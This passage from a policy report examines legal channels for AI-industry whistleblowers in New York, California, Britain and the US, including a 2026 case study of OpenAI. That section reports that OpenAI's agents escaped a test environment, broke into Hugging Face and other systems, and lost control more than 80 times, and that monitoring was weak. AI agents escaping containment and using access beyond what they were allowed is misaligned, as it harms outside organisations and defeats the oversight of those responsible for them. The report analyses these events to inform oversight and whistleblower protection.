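An insider who reports an incident to DIGIT gets some secrecy, because the Act exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, whoever files them. But DIGIT can pass reports to other government bodies, and the Act does not require it to remove the insider's name first. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sharing confidential safety reports among states through an existing platform for financial regulators. More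 regulators would then learn of a danger, but if the platform also carried insiders' reports, more officials would see details that could identify the insiders.

### Is DIGIT closer to a competent regulator?

An attorney general's office usually takes up AI when it has a case to bring. DIGIT will read the same companies' risk summaries every few months, so its staff should learn what a normal summary looks like and notice when something is missing. DIGIT can also write rules, and may consider requiring companies to provide more information after an incident or to send it their safety frameworks.

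The fees may matter even more. Large developers will share the cost of running DIGIT, which neither earlier versions of the bill nor California's law required, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If the office cost $5 million a year and five companies paid equal shares, each would owe $1 million, roughly the yearly pay of two Anthropic engineers. The state could hire expensive specialists without taking money from schools or hospitals. Few states have this option, and StateScoop cites a November 2026 survey of state technology officials in which 56% had no dedicated AI budget and 75% called insufficient staffing a major challenge.

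An office funded by fees from a handful of companies may hesitate to offend them. The Department of Financial Services faces the same risk, since banks and insurers pay for much of its work, yet Jones Walker credits it with a reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement. However, the department built that reputation with companies that need its licence and have to open their books to its examiners. The RAISE Act does not let DIGIT inspect a laboratory, test a model or stop a release because the model is dangerous. Developers must register to operate in New York, but the fine for not registering is $1,000 a day, which a company at the $500 million revenue threshold earns in about a minute.

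Neither office has shown that it can judge a technical report. DIGIT's first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) reports that department staff with experience in cybersecurity and AI were already working on the law and that more hires would follow. Cristy Phillips, who leads ASSET, was previously special counsel in the Economic Justice Division. Her unit was still hiring in November.

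DIGIT has a better chance than the attorney general of becoming a competent regulator, because it has its own income and ongoing oversight of the companies. For now, the attorney general is the better recipient for insiders' disclosures, because she has subpoena power, larger penalties and a portal designed for anonymous sources. DIGIT could improve its channel without new legislation by accepting anonymous incident reports and committing to review those from insiders.

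Both offices could lose much of their AI work if the federal government overrides state AI laws. Spangler reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 created a task force to challenge such laws in court. Section 740, like California's general statute, would probably remain in force.

### Insiders who work in California

The RAISE Act applies to any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in New York. That includes any widely used chatbot, wherever its developer is based. Information from an engineer in San Francisco can therefore help New York bring a case.

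Section 740 probably would not protect that engineer. The statute does not mention work outside the state, and New York courts presume that state laws apply only within its borders unless lawmakers clearly say otherwise. Section 740 should cover staff in the New York offices of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and people who work from home in the state. Most AI safety staff work in California and would have to rely on California law, even when they send their reports to New York. A retaliation clause in the RAISE Act might have covered them, because the Act applies to developers based on where their models operate.

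California's general statute may cover part of the gap, because it protects reports of violations to any government agency, which probably includes New York's attorney general. A company that falsifies its safety report breaks both SB 53 and the RAISE Act, so a California engineer could report the false statement to both states with a good claim to protection. The claim is weaker if the company broke only New York law, for example by taking ten days to report an incident, which misses New York's deadline but not California's. A California court would then have to decide whether "state" law in the statute includes the laws of other states.

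A California engineer who reports a danger to New York is least protected when the danger breaks no law. SB 53 almost certainly does not protect such a report to another state's attorney general. An engineer in San Francisco could therefore lose his job for sending Attorney General James the same warning that a colleague in Manhattan could send with legal protection.

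## AI safety institutes: technical expertise without enforcement powers

California and New York have not yet shown that their officials can judge a technical report about a dangerous model. Britain and the United States each have a government institute whose staff test such models, so an engineer who wrote to one of them would not have to explain most of the technical background. The institute could advise her employer but could not force it to act.

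### What the institutes test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself as a research organisation within a government department. Its staff get access to new models before release and try to make them misbehave. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI specialists needed about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot. AISI sends such findings to the company, which tries to fix the problem and reports back. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

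The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. It was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until President Trump ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

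In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the centre test their models before release. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated similar agreements they had made in 2024. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST. Companies often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can also measure capabilities that the safeguards would otherwise hide. Some testing can take place in classified settings, according to JBizNews' *U.S. Government Expands AI Safety Testing to Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*.

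The US centre's director resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026) described a "tiny" division that still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. An insider who writes to the centre can't be sure how far up the government the letter will go.

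### Access by permission

Neither institute can compel a company to hand over a model or a document, order it to change anything, or fine it. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that AISI is not a regulator. The committee warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. The report lists ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of legal powers to get access to models and to stop their release.

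AISI lost access to new models from the leading American companies in September 2026, when the White House asked the companies to withhold them until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, but AISI had no legal means of getting it back sooner.

The American arrangements are voluntary too. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration presented its June executive order on reviewing frontier models as a collaboration with willing companies. In August officials met AI companies to settle a voluntary framework for those reviews (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). The White House decided to share the details only with selected companies (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Most employees therefore can't tell whether their company is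 following the framework, and breaking it would not in itself be illegal. In June a House committee approved a bill that would give the centre a statutory basis and authorise its funding (Roll Call, 2026, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*).

AI safety institutes depend on what companies choose to show them, so an insider could tell them things they have no other way to learn. Suppose a company gives testers a cautious version of its model but plans to sell a less cautious one. The test results would be accurate only for the version that customers won't use. If an employee disclosed the switch, the institute could ask for the right model or tell ministers that its results don't apply to the one the company plans to sell.

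Neither institute appears to have published a procedure for reports from company insiders, and no whistleblower law requires either to keep an insider's name secret. Both routinely share findings with companies, which is sensible for testing but risky for a source. If AISI suddenly asked a developer about a second version of its model, the developer would first ask who had known about it.

### Britain's prescribed persons

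British law calls the regulators on its official list "prescribed persons". A worker who reports to one of them meets an easier legal test than a worker who goes to the press. Ministers can add a body to the list by order, without a new act of Parliament. The Security Industry Authority, which licenses private security guards, was added this way through an order laid before Parliament on 1 May 2026, according to its *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026).

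AISI does not appear to be a prescribed person, and it was not on the list in 2025. The government's page for the list, *Whistleblowing* (2023), records that several bodies were added on 2 June 2026, but nothing suggests that AISI was one of them. That November, the Commons committee still included insufficient protection for whistleblowers among its ten gaps. Anyone thinking of writing to AISI should check the current list first.

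If AISI isn't on the UK list of prescribed persons, a worker's report to it has to meet the same extra conditions as a report to a newspaper. Choosing AISI would still help her, because a tribunal has to consider who received the information when it decides whether the disclosure was reasonable. A report to a government laboratory that keeps the details confidential is easier to defend than a post on social media.

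An engineer has other options on the list of prescribed persons. The Health and Safety Executive, which enforces workplace safety law, can receive reports of dangers to the public from a company's work. She could argue that this covers a model that helps people make nerve agents, though the inspectors would have little idea how to use her test logs. Members of Parliament are also prescribed persons, for any matter that falls to another body on the list. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic gave evidence to the committee in October 2026, and it put their concerns to company representatives at the same session. AISI appeared on a later panel that day. The former employees may have wanted publicity as well as expertise, as Arturo Béjar did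 when he went to the US Senate.

Adding AISI to the list would cost the government very little and would spare insiders the harder test, but it would give AISI no new powers over the companies. AISI would also need a few staff to receive reports who take no part in its daily conversations with developers, because a tester who has just read an insider's email may find it hard to act naturally in a meeting with the insider's employer.

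### Is the US centre a "federal authority"?

A covered employee in California can also report a catastrophic danger to "a federal authority". SB 53 does not define this term, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks it may not include members of Congress.

The US centre has a better claim than a senator to count as an "authority", because it belongs to a federal department and studies these dangers. An employer's lawyer would reply that an authority must have legal powers, and that the centre has none over AI companies. But the same objection would apply to every other federal body, since none has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. If a court accepted it, the phrase would mean almost nothing, so the centre probably counts. Nobody has tested this, though, and a covered employee can avoid the uncertainty by reporting to the attorney general first.

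Reports of lawbreaking are simpler, because California's general statute covers reports to any government agency. The employee who knew about the switched model might qualify, because knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is a federal crime, even if the company had no duty to speak to the agency. If managers told the centre that it was testing the version they planned to release, an employee could report that lie as a suspected violation without estimating how many people the model might kill. Britain has no such general crime for lying to officials.

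Senator Grassley's federal bill might not protect an insider who reports to the centre, because NIST is neither a regulator nor a law enforcement agency. Congress could fix this by naming the centre in the bill.

| Law | Report to a government institute | Report to a private evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| California's general statute (violations) | Protected | Not protected |
| SB 53 (catastrophic dangers) | Probably protected, for covered employees | Not protected |
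| New York's section 740 | Protected, normally after telling a supervisor | Not protected |
| Senator Grassley's bill | Doubtful | Probably not protected |
| British law | Same conditions as for the press, unless the institute is on the official list | Same conditions as for the press, unless the employer authorised such reports |

### Expertise without a case to bring

An institute is most useful to an insider whose evidence is hard to interpret or dangerous to share. If a researcher finds that a model can correct a novice's mistakes in growing a pathogen, the proof may be a transcript containing the corrections. A general hotline is a poor place to send it. The US centre can work in classified settings, and its staff could repeat the experiment on a version of the model without safeguards. They might know within days whether the researcher was right, whereas an attorney general's office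 might first need to hire a biologist.

That speed helps a lot when the company is willing to listen. Managers who dismiss an employee's worry may take it seriously when government testers reach the same result. The expertise helps much less if the managers already know the result and have decided to release the model anyway. AISI can then advise ministers, but they have no legal power to stop the release, and the company could respond by giving AISI less access next time.

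An insider who wants both the institute's opinion and legal protection can report to a recipient named in the statute and send the institute a copy. The drawback is that two bodies will then hold a document that could identify her.

### An institute as adviser

The insider would be safer reporting only to an authority with legal powers and letting it consult the institute. In the pathogen case, the researcher could call the California attorney general's hotline. Staff there would remove her name and other identifying details, then ask the centre whether the transcript shows what she thinks it shows. If the centre said yes, the state could investigate whether the company had broken a promise in its safety framework or made a false statement in its transparency report. SB 53 allows this sharing but does not require the office to remove the name first, so the office would have to adopt that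 rule itself.

The Commons committee favours a similar division of labour on a larger scale, in which researchers inform the government and the government, accountable to Parliament, decides which risks society should accept. The EU has combined the two jobs in its AI Office, which employs technical specialists and can fine companies.

Companies would understandably object, because they give the institutes unreleased models expecting private advice, and they may stop if the results could turn up in a lawsuit. An institute can avoid much of this problem by judging only the material that the authority sends it and leaving what it learned under its testing agreements out of its answer. New York's attorney general, for example, could subpoena a company's test records and ask the centre's specialists to interpret them.

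A state attorney general may well hesitate to send an insider's evidence to a centre whose staff report, even informally, to a White House that wants to overturn state AI laws. Until that changes, California and New York would do better to hire their own experts or retain university scientists under strict confidentiality terms.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six companies signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, each company should have four layers of control:

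- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. In early December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027. They set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

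An auditor could help insiders by asking about issues that staff would otherwise have to raise on their own. A safety researcher who is asked directly about a failed test can answer as part of her job. But the company picks and pays the auditor, and none of the four layers gives employees a right to speak to the auditor freely. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. This is a good question, even though Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain from stricter rules about who may do them.

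The accord may matter more once companies discuss it publicly. If a large developer announces that its auditor found that its controls against bioweapons misuse work, but an employee knows the auditor never saw the worst results, the announcement may be a materially false statement under SB 53. Any employee could then report it to the attorney general with protection.

### Telling a private evaluator

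Outside evaluators such as Apollo Research, a British firm, often understand the models as well as the government's testers do. An employee may already know an evaluator's staff and be tempted to talk to them informally, but doing so is legally much riskier than writing to a government office.

Whistleblower statutes in California and New York protect disclosures only to listed recipients, which do not include private evaluators. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials and lawyers does not cover disclosures to evaluators. A company could also sue an evaluator's staff for accepting a trade secret if they knew the source had a duty to keep it secret. If the company sued the employee who made the disclosure, its lawyers could demand the evaluator's emails. The evaluator probably could not refuse to name a source, as journalists in California usually can.

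An evaluator that passes the warning on also risks losing its contract with the company. SB 53 doesn't protect evaluation providers from retaliation for reporting to the state or helping a government investigation, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

Even authorised contact can become dangerous for an employee if her employer later decides that she said too much. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two days after the accord was signed, including one who had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. It adds that OpenAI accused them of mishandling sensitive information, which they dispute. An employee in that job should get written instructions on what she may share. If her managers refuse to release something she believes the evaluator needs, she should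 take it to a government recipient, ideally after seeing a lawyer.

Companies could remove much of this risk themselves. British law treats a worker's report to an outside body as a report to the employer, the easiest kind to protect, if the employer's procedure authorises it. A developer with a London office could therefore name its evaluator in its whistleblowing policy and give staff there a protected route to people who understand the technology. In California, a developer could hire an evaluator to run the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires. The evaluator would probably understand the reports better than a compliance lawyer, but the developer could still replace the evaluator when the contract ended.

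## OpenAI in 2026: employee warnings, dismissals and a state lawsuit

OpenAI employees took safety concerns to executives and to the press in 2026. That autumn the company dismissed three researchers in a dispute over their contacts with outside safety groups, and California sued it over what its AI agents had done during tests. The state already had a hotline for AI insiders, but no public source shows that anyone at OpenAI used it.

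### Two warnings about monitoring

Months before July, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. The two employees said the company added no security measures afterwards, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report from 29 September. The Times saw the messages, which document the warning and the reply, but the claim that the company added no measures rests on the employees' word.

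In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts AI models.

The emails identified a weakness that mattered, though they do not show that anyone predicted this attack. In late October OpenAI said that its new monitors had flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead in a replay of the incident (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The replay probably overstates how well the monitors work, because an attack is much easier to catch when you already know how it went. It still supports the employees' view that closer monitoring was worth some delay.

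The two employees told their employer first, as most whistleblower laws encourage. When that failed, they could have gone to the California attorney general, but they are only known to have gone to the Times, for reasons that are not public.

### The dismissals

OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026, and the reason is still disputed. California law presumes retaliation if an employer dismisses an employee within 90 days of a protected report, but this would help the executive only if they had made such a report.

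Around 1 October OpenAI dismissed three more people, all safety researchers. Their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, describes their work. Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning. He was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, when it investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang had led a team at Britain's AI Security Institute and co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of the evaluation firm Apollo Research, tested models for misaligned behaviour and also worked on the Hugging Face investigation.

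OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out. It did not give more specific reasons (Chan, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

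The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information with anyone outside the company and did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. They also deny being the source of a leak to the press. Each has given a separate account:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, which he says was his job.
- Balesni was working on a commitment among AI companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He says that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them, and that OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations.
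- Wang says she accidentally opened an executive's email, which an IT error had left available to her, and reported it within minutes.

The accounts of Wang's email and of what OpenAI told Balesni come from the opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors, who support AI whistleblowers and side with the researchers.

OpenAI reportedly acted after checking the researchers' personal phones. Constantin writes that it found they had turned on disappearing messages in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Many people use this setting routinely, so it doesn't prove the researchers shared anything improper. But it leaves them without a record that might have cleared them and gives an employer that already distrusts them a reason to suspect misconduct.

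The dispute depends on what they shared and whether the company had authorised it. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. If a researcher had given an outsider a detailed plan of the company's internal systems, OpenAI would have had a serious security reason to act, whatever the researcher's motives. However, OpenAI had given METR and Redwood six days of access after the Hugging Face break-in, and someone assigned to help those investigators would have had to tell them something about the systems the agents had escaped from. OpenAI has not published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which of these is closer to what happened.

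Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may have discouraged other employees from speaking. Korbak and colleagues wrote to the company's safety oversight bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to work in ways that had been normal a month earlier. They are not neutral witnesses, but their point that the rules were unclear is sound. On 12 September, less than three weeks before the dismissals, Sam Altman had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have. An employee who had read that remark could easily misjudge what the company would allow.

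### Questions from Congress

Twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the three researchers "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to dismiss employees who share safety information. They asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether the company had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. The letter contained 11 sets of questions, with answers due by 13 November.

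The lawmakers also raised the two earlier warnings. Casar had already written to OpenAI about its security, and the lawmakers pointed out that the company's reply of 31 August had not mentioned the emails. Congress and the public learned of the warnings from the Times.

The letter had no legal force, because members of Congress cannot compel answers by writing as individuals. No reply from OpenAI appears to have been published. The lawmakers also asked the company to continue its pause on its most capable models until independent oversight was in place. According to California's complaint, OpenAI's training pause had already ended on 1 October, four weeks before the letter.

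### The legal grounds of California's lawsuit

Several authorities were investigating OpenAI by the end of September. Alabama had prepared a subpoena in August, the European Commission was making inquiries, and the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly examining safety practices at both OpenAI and Anthropic. In September, California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. His office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena that OpenAI received on 30 September. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November.

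The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws, neither written for AI. One is the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public its experiments were strictly controlled and constantly overseen, although it had missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the July attack that agents were escaping. Unlike Frances Haugen's lawyers, who relied on the effect of misleading statements on investors, Bonta can rely on their effect on customers and the public.

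The Unfair Competition Law also lets the state sue over conduct that another law forbids. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, Bonta alleges that OpenAI failed to set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. Such a failure could also violate SB 53, which the title page does not cite, perhaps because suing under a well-tested law is less risky than bringing the first case under a new one.

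The other ground is public nuisance, an old legal doctrine that covers conditions harmful to a whole community, such as a polluted river or a blocked road. Bonta argues that unsafe tests are a nuisance because almost any system connected to the internet could be the next target. OpenAI could answer that its agents harmed particular organisations, and that the risk of another escape is too uncertain to count as an injury to the public.

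That argument matters a great deal to insiders who want to report a danger that breaks no specific rule. If a court accepts that reckless testing can be a public nuisance, the attorney general could sue over some dangers that no AI statute covers. Any employee could then be protected for reporting such a danger as a suspected violation of law. No court has yet ruled on the argument in this case.

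The state wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. It also wants the company to give up profits from the practices at issue and pay up to $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each defendant, the penalties would total at most $400,000. The total could be far larger if the court counted every customer OpenAI misled. Even so, the order would probably matter more than the money, because it could require the monitoring that the two employees asked for.

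OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that depart from their instructions or goals. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Pusateri also said the company would keep working constructively with the attorney general's office.

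Pusateri has a point about the rest of the industry, since an Anthropic model also gained unauthorised access to other organisations during tests. That may be a reason to investigate Anthropic too, but it does not rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards. The improvements since July could persuade a judge that a broad order is unnecessary, but they are less relevant to whether OpenAI broke the law before then.

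### More than 80 losses of control

Bonta's lawyers write in the complaint that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026).

The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted. An agent that briefly reached a forbidden website and a group of agents that attacked another company might each count as one loss of control. The complaint mentions attacks on software databases, information websites, foreign government health records and OpenAI's own internal systems, but its introduction does not specify how many of the 80 were that serious. Nolan reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 outside organisations to misaligned activity by its agents,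 but this is a count of organisations and cannot be compared directly with the number of incidents.

Bonta's complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), the complaint says the company responded to subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications" about selected incidents.

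Pusateri did not address this charge specifically in the statement. Large companies often dispute the scope of a subpoena and hand over documents in stages, and seven weeks is a short time to collect the records of 80 incidents. But blog posts and messages that OpenAI had already sent to outsiders would have been quick to collect, and the state would learn least from them about what executives knew. By suing, Bonta gained the power to demand documents and question witnesses under oath, and a judge can settle disputes over what OpenAI must produce.

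### What an insider could have told the state

Investigators can subpoena only what they know or guess exists. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) defined the "July 2026 Intrusion" broadly, to cover any incident that month in which OpenAI's models gained unauthorised access to a computer, network or account. Yet the escape that reached RubyGems happened in May, outside that definition, although another part of the subpoena might cover it. An employee who knew about the May escape could have told the lawyers that they needed an earlier start date.

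If an engineer told Bonta's office that the security team keeps a spreadsheet of every escape, with dates, severity scores and the name of the manager who reviewed each one, the office could demand that specific spreadsheet. OpenAI could still object, but a blog post would not plausibly satisfy the demand. The engineer could also explain which internal reports the redacted messages were based on, and whether the company had left out whole categories of incident.

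An insider could be even more useful in showing what OpenAI knew. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later, but the state alleges there were earlier signs. Someone who saw an alert in June could say who else received it and what they decided. The two employees' emails would also help, because they show executives receiving a warning about monitoring and putting the release schedule first. Bonta accuses OpenAI of acting "knowingly", and those emails are better evidence of that than anything the company is known to have given his office.

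The Times article appeared the day before OpenAI received the subpoena. The state learned from the article that the emails existed, but the article did not include the employees' names or the dates. If either employee had sent the emails to the attorney general's office when the executives dismissed the warning, the office would have had them months earlier.

An early report might not have prevented the July attack. The attorney general's office cannot halt a test without going to court, so it would have had to understand the problem and persuade OpenAI to act. Even after a real break-in, the office's subpoena produced little useful information in seven weeks. A letter from the attorney general might still have made executives take the monitoring more seriously than two emails from staff did. OpenAI would also have found it harder to say afterwards that it had been surprised.

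An insider's evidence has limits. An engineer may know about only ten of 80 incidents, and a screenshot could leave out the message that explains it. Legal advice to the company is usually privileged, so an employee who sends it to the state could create problems for the state's case and for themselves. Bonta's office would therefore still need to get the records from OpenAI.

Neither Bonta's public statements nor press accounts of the lawsuit mention a report from an insider. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees warning of an "irreversible loss of control", but does not say that they sent the warning to his office. The lack of any mention is weak evidence that no insider reported to his office, since a careful investigator would conceal a source who still worked at the company.

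### Which communications the law protects

The emails to executives were probably protected if the two employees worked in California and reasonably believed that OpenAI was breaking the law. An email saying that tests lacked the monitoring OpenAI had promised in its safety framework would have a good claim to protection, because breaking that promise could violate SB 53. If an email only called the monitoring inadequate, the company's lawyers could more easily dismiss it as a disagreement about good practice. Members of the safety team might also have been protected for reporting a catastrophic danger, but only if they believed an escape could cause harm on the scale SB 53 requires. The Times report does not say that OpenAI punished either employee.

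Speaking to the Times had no such protection, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, whom Nolan quotes, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations. He added that the law probably should not protect such disclosures, and that he had no firm opinion on the dismissals because too little was known about them. On his reading, it is doubtful that the three researchers legally count as whistleblowers if they only talked to METR or Redwood. The researchers dispute that they disclosed anything confidential.

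The researchers might have a better claim based on what they told their own managers. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, 72 days before 1 October. If Korbak or Balesni reported a suspected violation internally while investigating the incident, the dismissals fell within California's 90-day presumption of retaliation. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed them anyway, and would point to its investigation of how they handled information. The researchers would ask whether it had dismissed others for similar conduct, a question the House Democrats also put to Altman. Nothing public shows whether any of the three made such a report.

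Reporting the same facts to the California attorney general would have been much safer. It would have been enough for an employee to reasonably believe that the missing monitoring breached OpenAI's framework, that the company's public assurances were misleading, or that the escape was possibly hacking. The federal immunity for revealing trade secrets to officials could cover details of the company's infrastructure. An employee's case has been even stronger since 16 November, when the attorney general alleged a violation in court, because OpenAI would struggle to argue that it was unreasonable to suspect one.

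EU law would probably have protected an employee in Dublin who reported to the EU's AI Office after 2 August 2026, while an employee in San Francisco would have had to rely mainly on anonymity.

| Communication | Would the law protect it? | What remains arguable |
|---|---|---|
| Email to executives about weak monitoring | Probably, in California | Whether the writer reasonably suspected a violation or only bad practice |
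| Interview with a newspaper | No, in California | Little |
| Messages to an outside researcher or evaluator | Probably not | Whether the company authorised them, and whether it was really punishing an internal report |
| Report to the California attorney general | Yes, if the employee reasonably suspects a violation | Whether a danger alone qualifies, and who may report it |
| Report to the AI Office from Dublin | Probably, since 2 August 2026 | Whether it was reasonable to think the AI Act covers tests |
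| Report to the AI Office from San Francisco | Probably not | Whether California law protects reports to a foreign regulator about conduct that also breaks American law |

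## What past whistleblowing shows about running a reporting office

The two OpenAI employees first warned their own executives about weak monitoring and eventually spoke to a newspaper. Whistleblowers in other industries have often followed a similar path. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowing cases to work out how a government office that receives reports about AI should operate.

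### Thirty well-known cases

The cases are a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and one on Wikipedia. They run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, most often intelligence and energy. Beri and Baker typically spent 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the motives.

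They preferred leaving a field blank to guessing, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 15 of the 30 people had a postgraduate degree and the education of five others is unknown, so the share is between 50% and 67%.

Half of the whistleblowers first reported inside the organisation, but by their last report at least 83% had gone outside it. Most made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

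At least 26 of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons, and at least ten had a grudge. Money was a motive in eight cases, although only four people used a legal process that could have paid them. It may have been the sole motive in one case, that of Harry Markopolos, who reported Bernard Madoff's Ponzi scheme.

Between 57% and 67% of the whistleblowers in the sample suffered retaliation. Harassment was the most common kind, at least six people lost their jobs unjustly, and four received death threats. Reporting hurt the careers of about half the sample, but it helped at least five people.

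Only four people tried to stay anonymous. All four succeeded at first, but two, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, were later identified.

The study has little direct evidence on whether whistleblowers who get advice fare better. Beri and Baker had the general impression that whistleblowers were often too distressed to make good decisions, and they cite an earlier study of 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers, half of whom reported stress-related health problems. Such distress is a good reason to offer advice.

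### What the sample cannot show

Everyone in the sample reported something, and every case became famous enough to get onto a list. At least 43% of these people feared retaliation but reported anyway. The sample leaves out people whom fear silenced, so that figure probably understates how much fear deters reporting. The findings may also overstate the role of moral motives. If colleagues who kept quiet cared just as much, a strong conscience does not explain who reports. Beri and Baker noted what they could about such colleagues but found the data too sparse to publish.

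The figure for anonymity is probably low because the lists favor named whistleblowers, as Beri and Baker acknowledge, since they make better news stories. An AI office should not conclude from this figure that few insiders want to be anonymous.

Thirty people is also a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random from all whistleblowers, finding that 17 suffered retaliation would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

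Beri and Baker make ten recommendations for an AI whistleblower programme:

1. Pay whistleblowers a large share of the penalty.
2. Set penalties high enough to cancel out the gain from breaking the law.
3. Forbid retaliation, and ideally enforce the ban proactively.
4. Offer witness protection when someone threatens violence.
5. Accept anonymous reports, through a lawyer or an online platform.
6. Use cybersecurity measures to protect whistleblowers' identities.
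7. Give the office enough staff and money to process reports well.
8. Publicise the programme with press releases and mandatory training.
9. Build trust by signalling that the office is effective, for example with endorsements from officials and industry leaders.
10. Advise people on how to report and whether they have reasonable cause.

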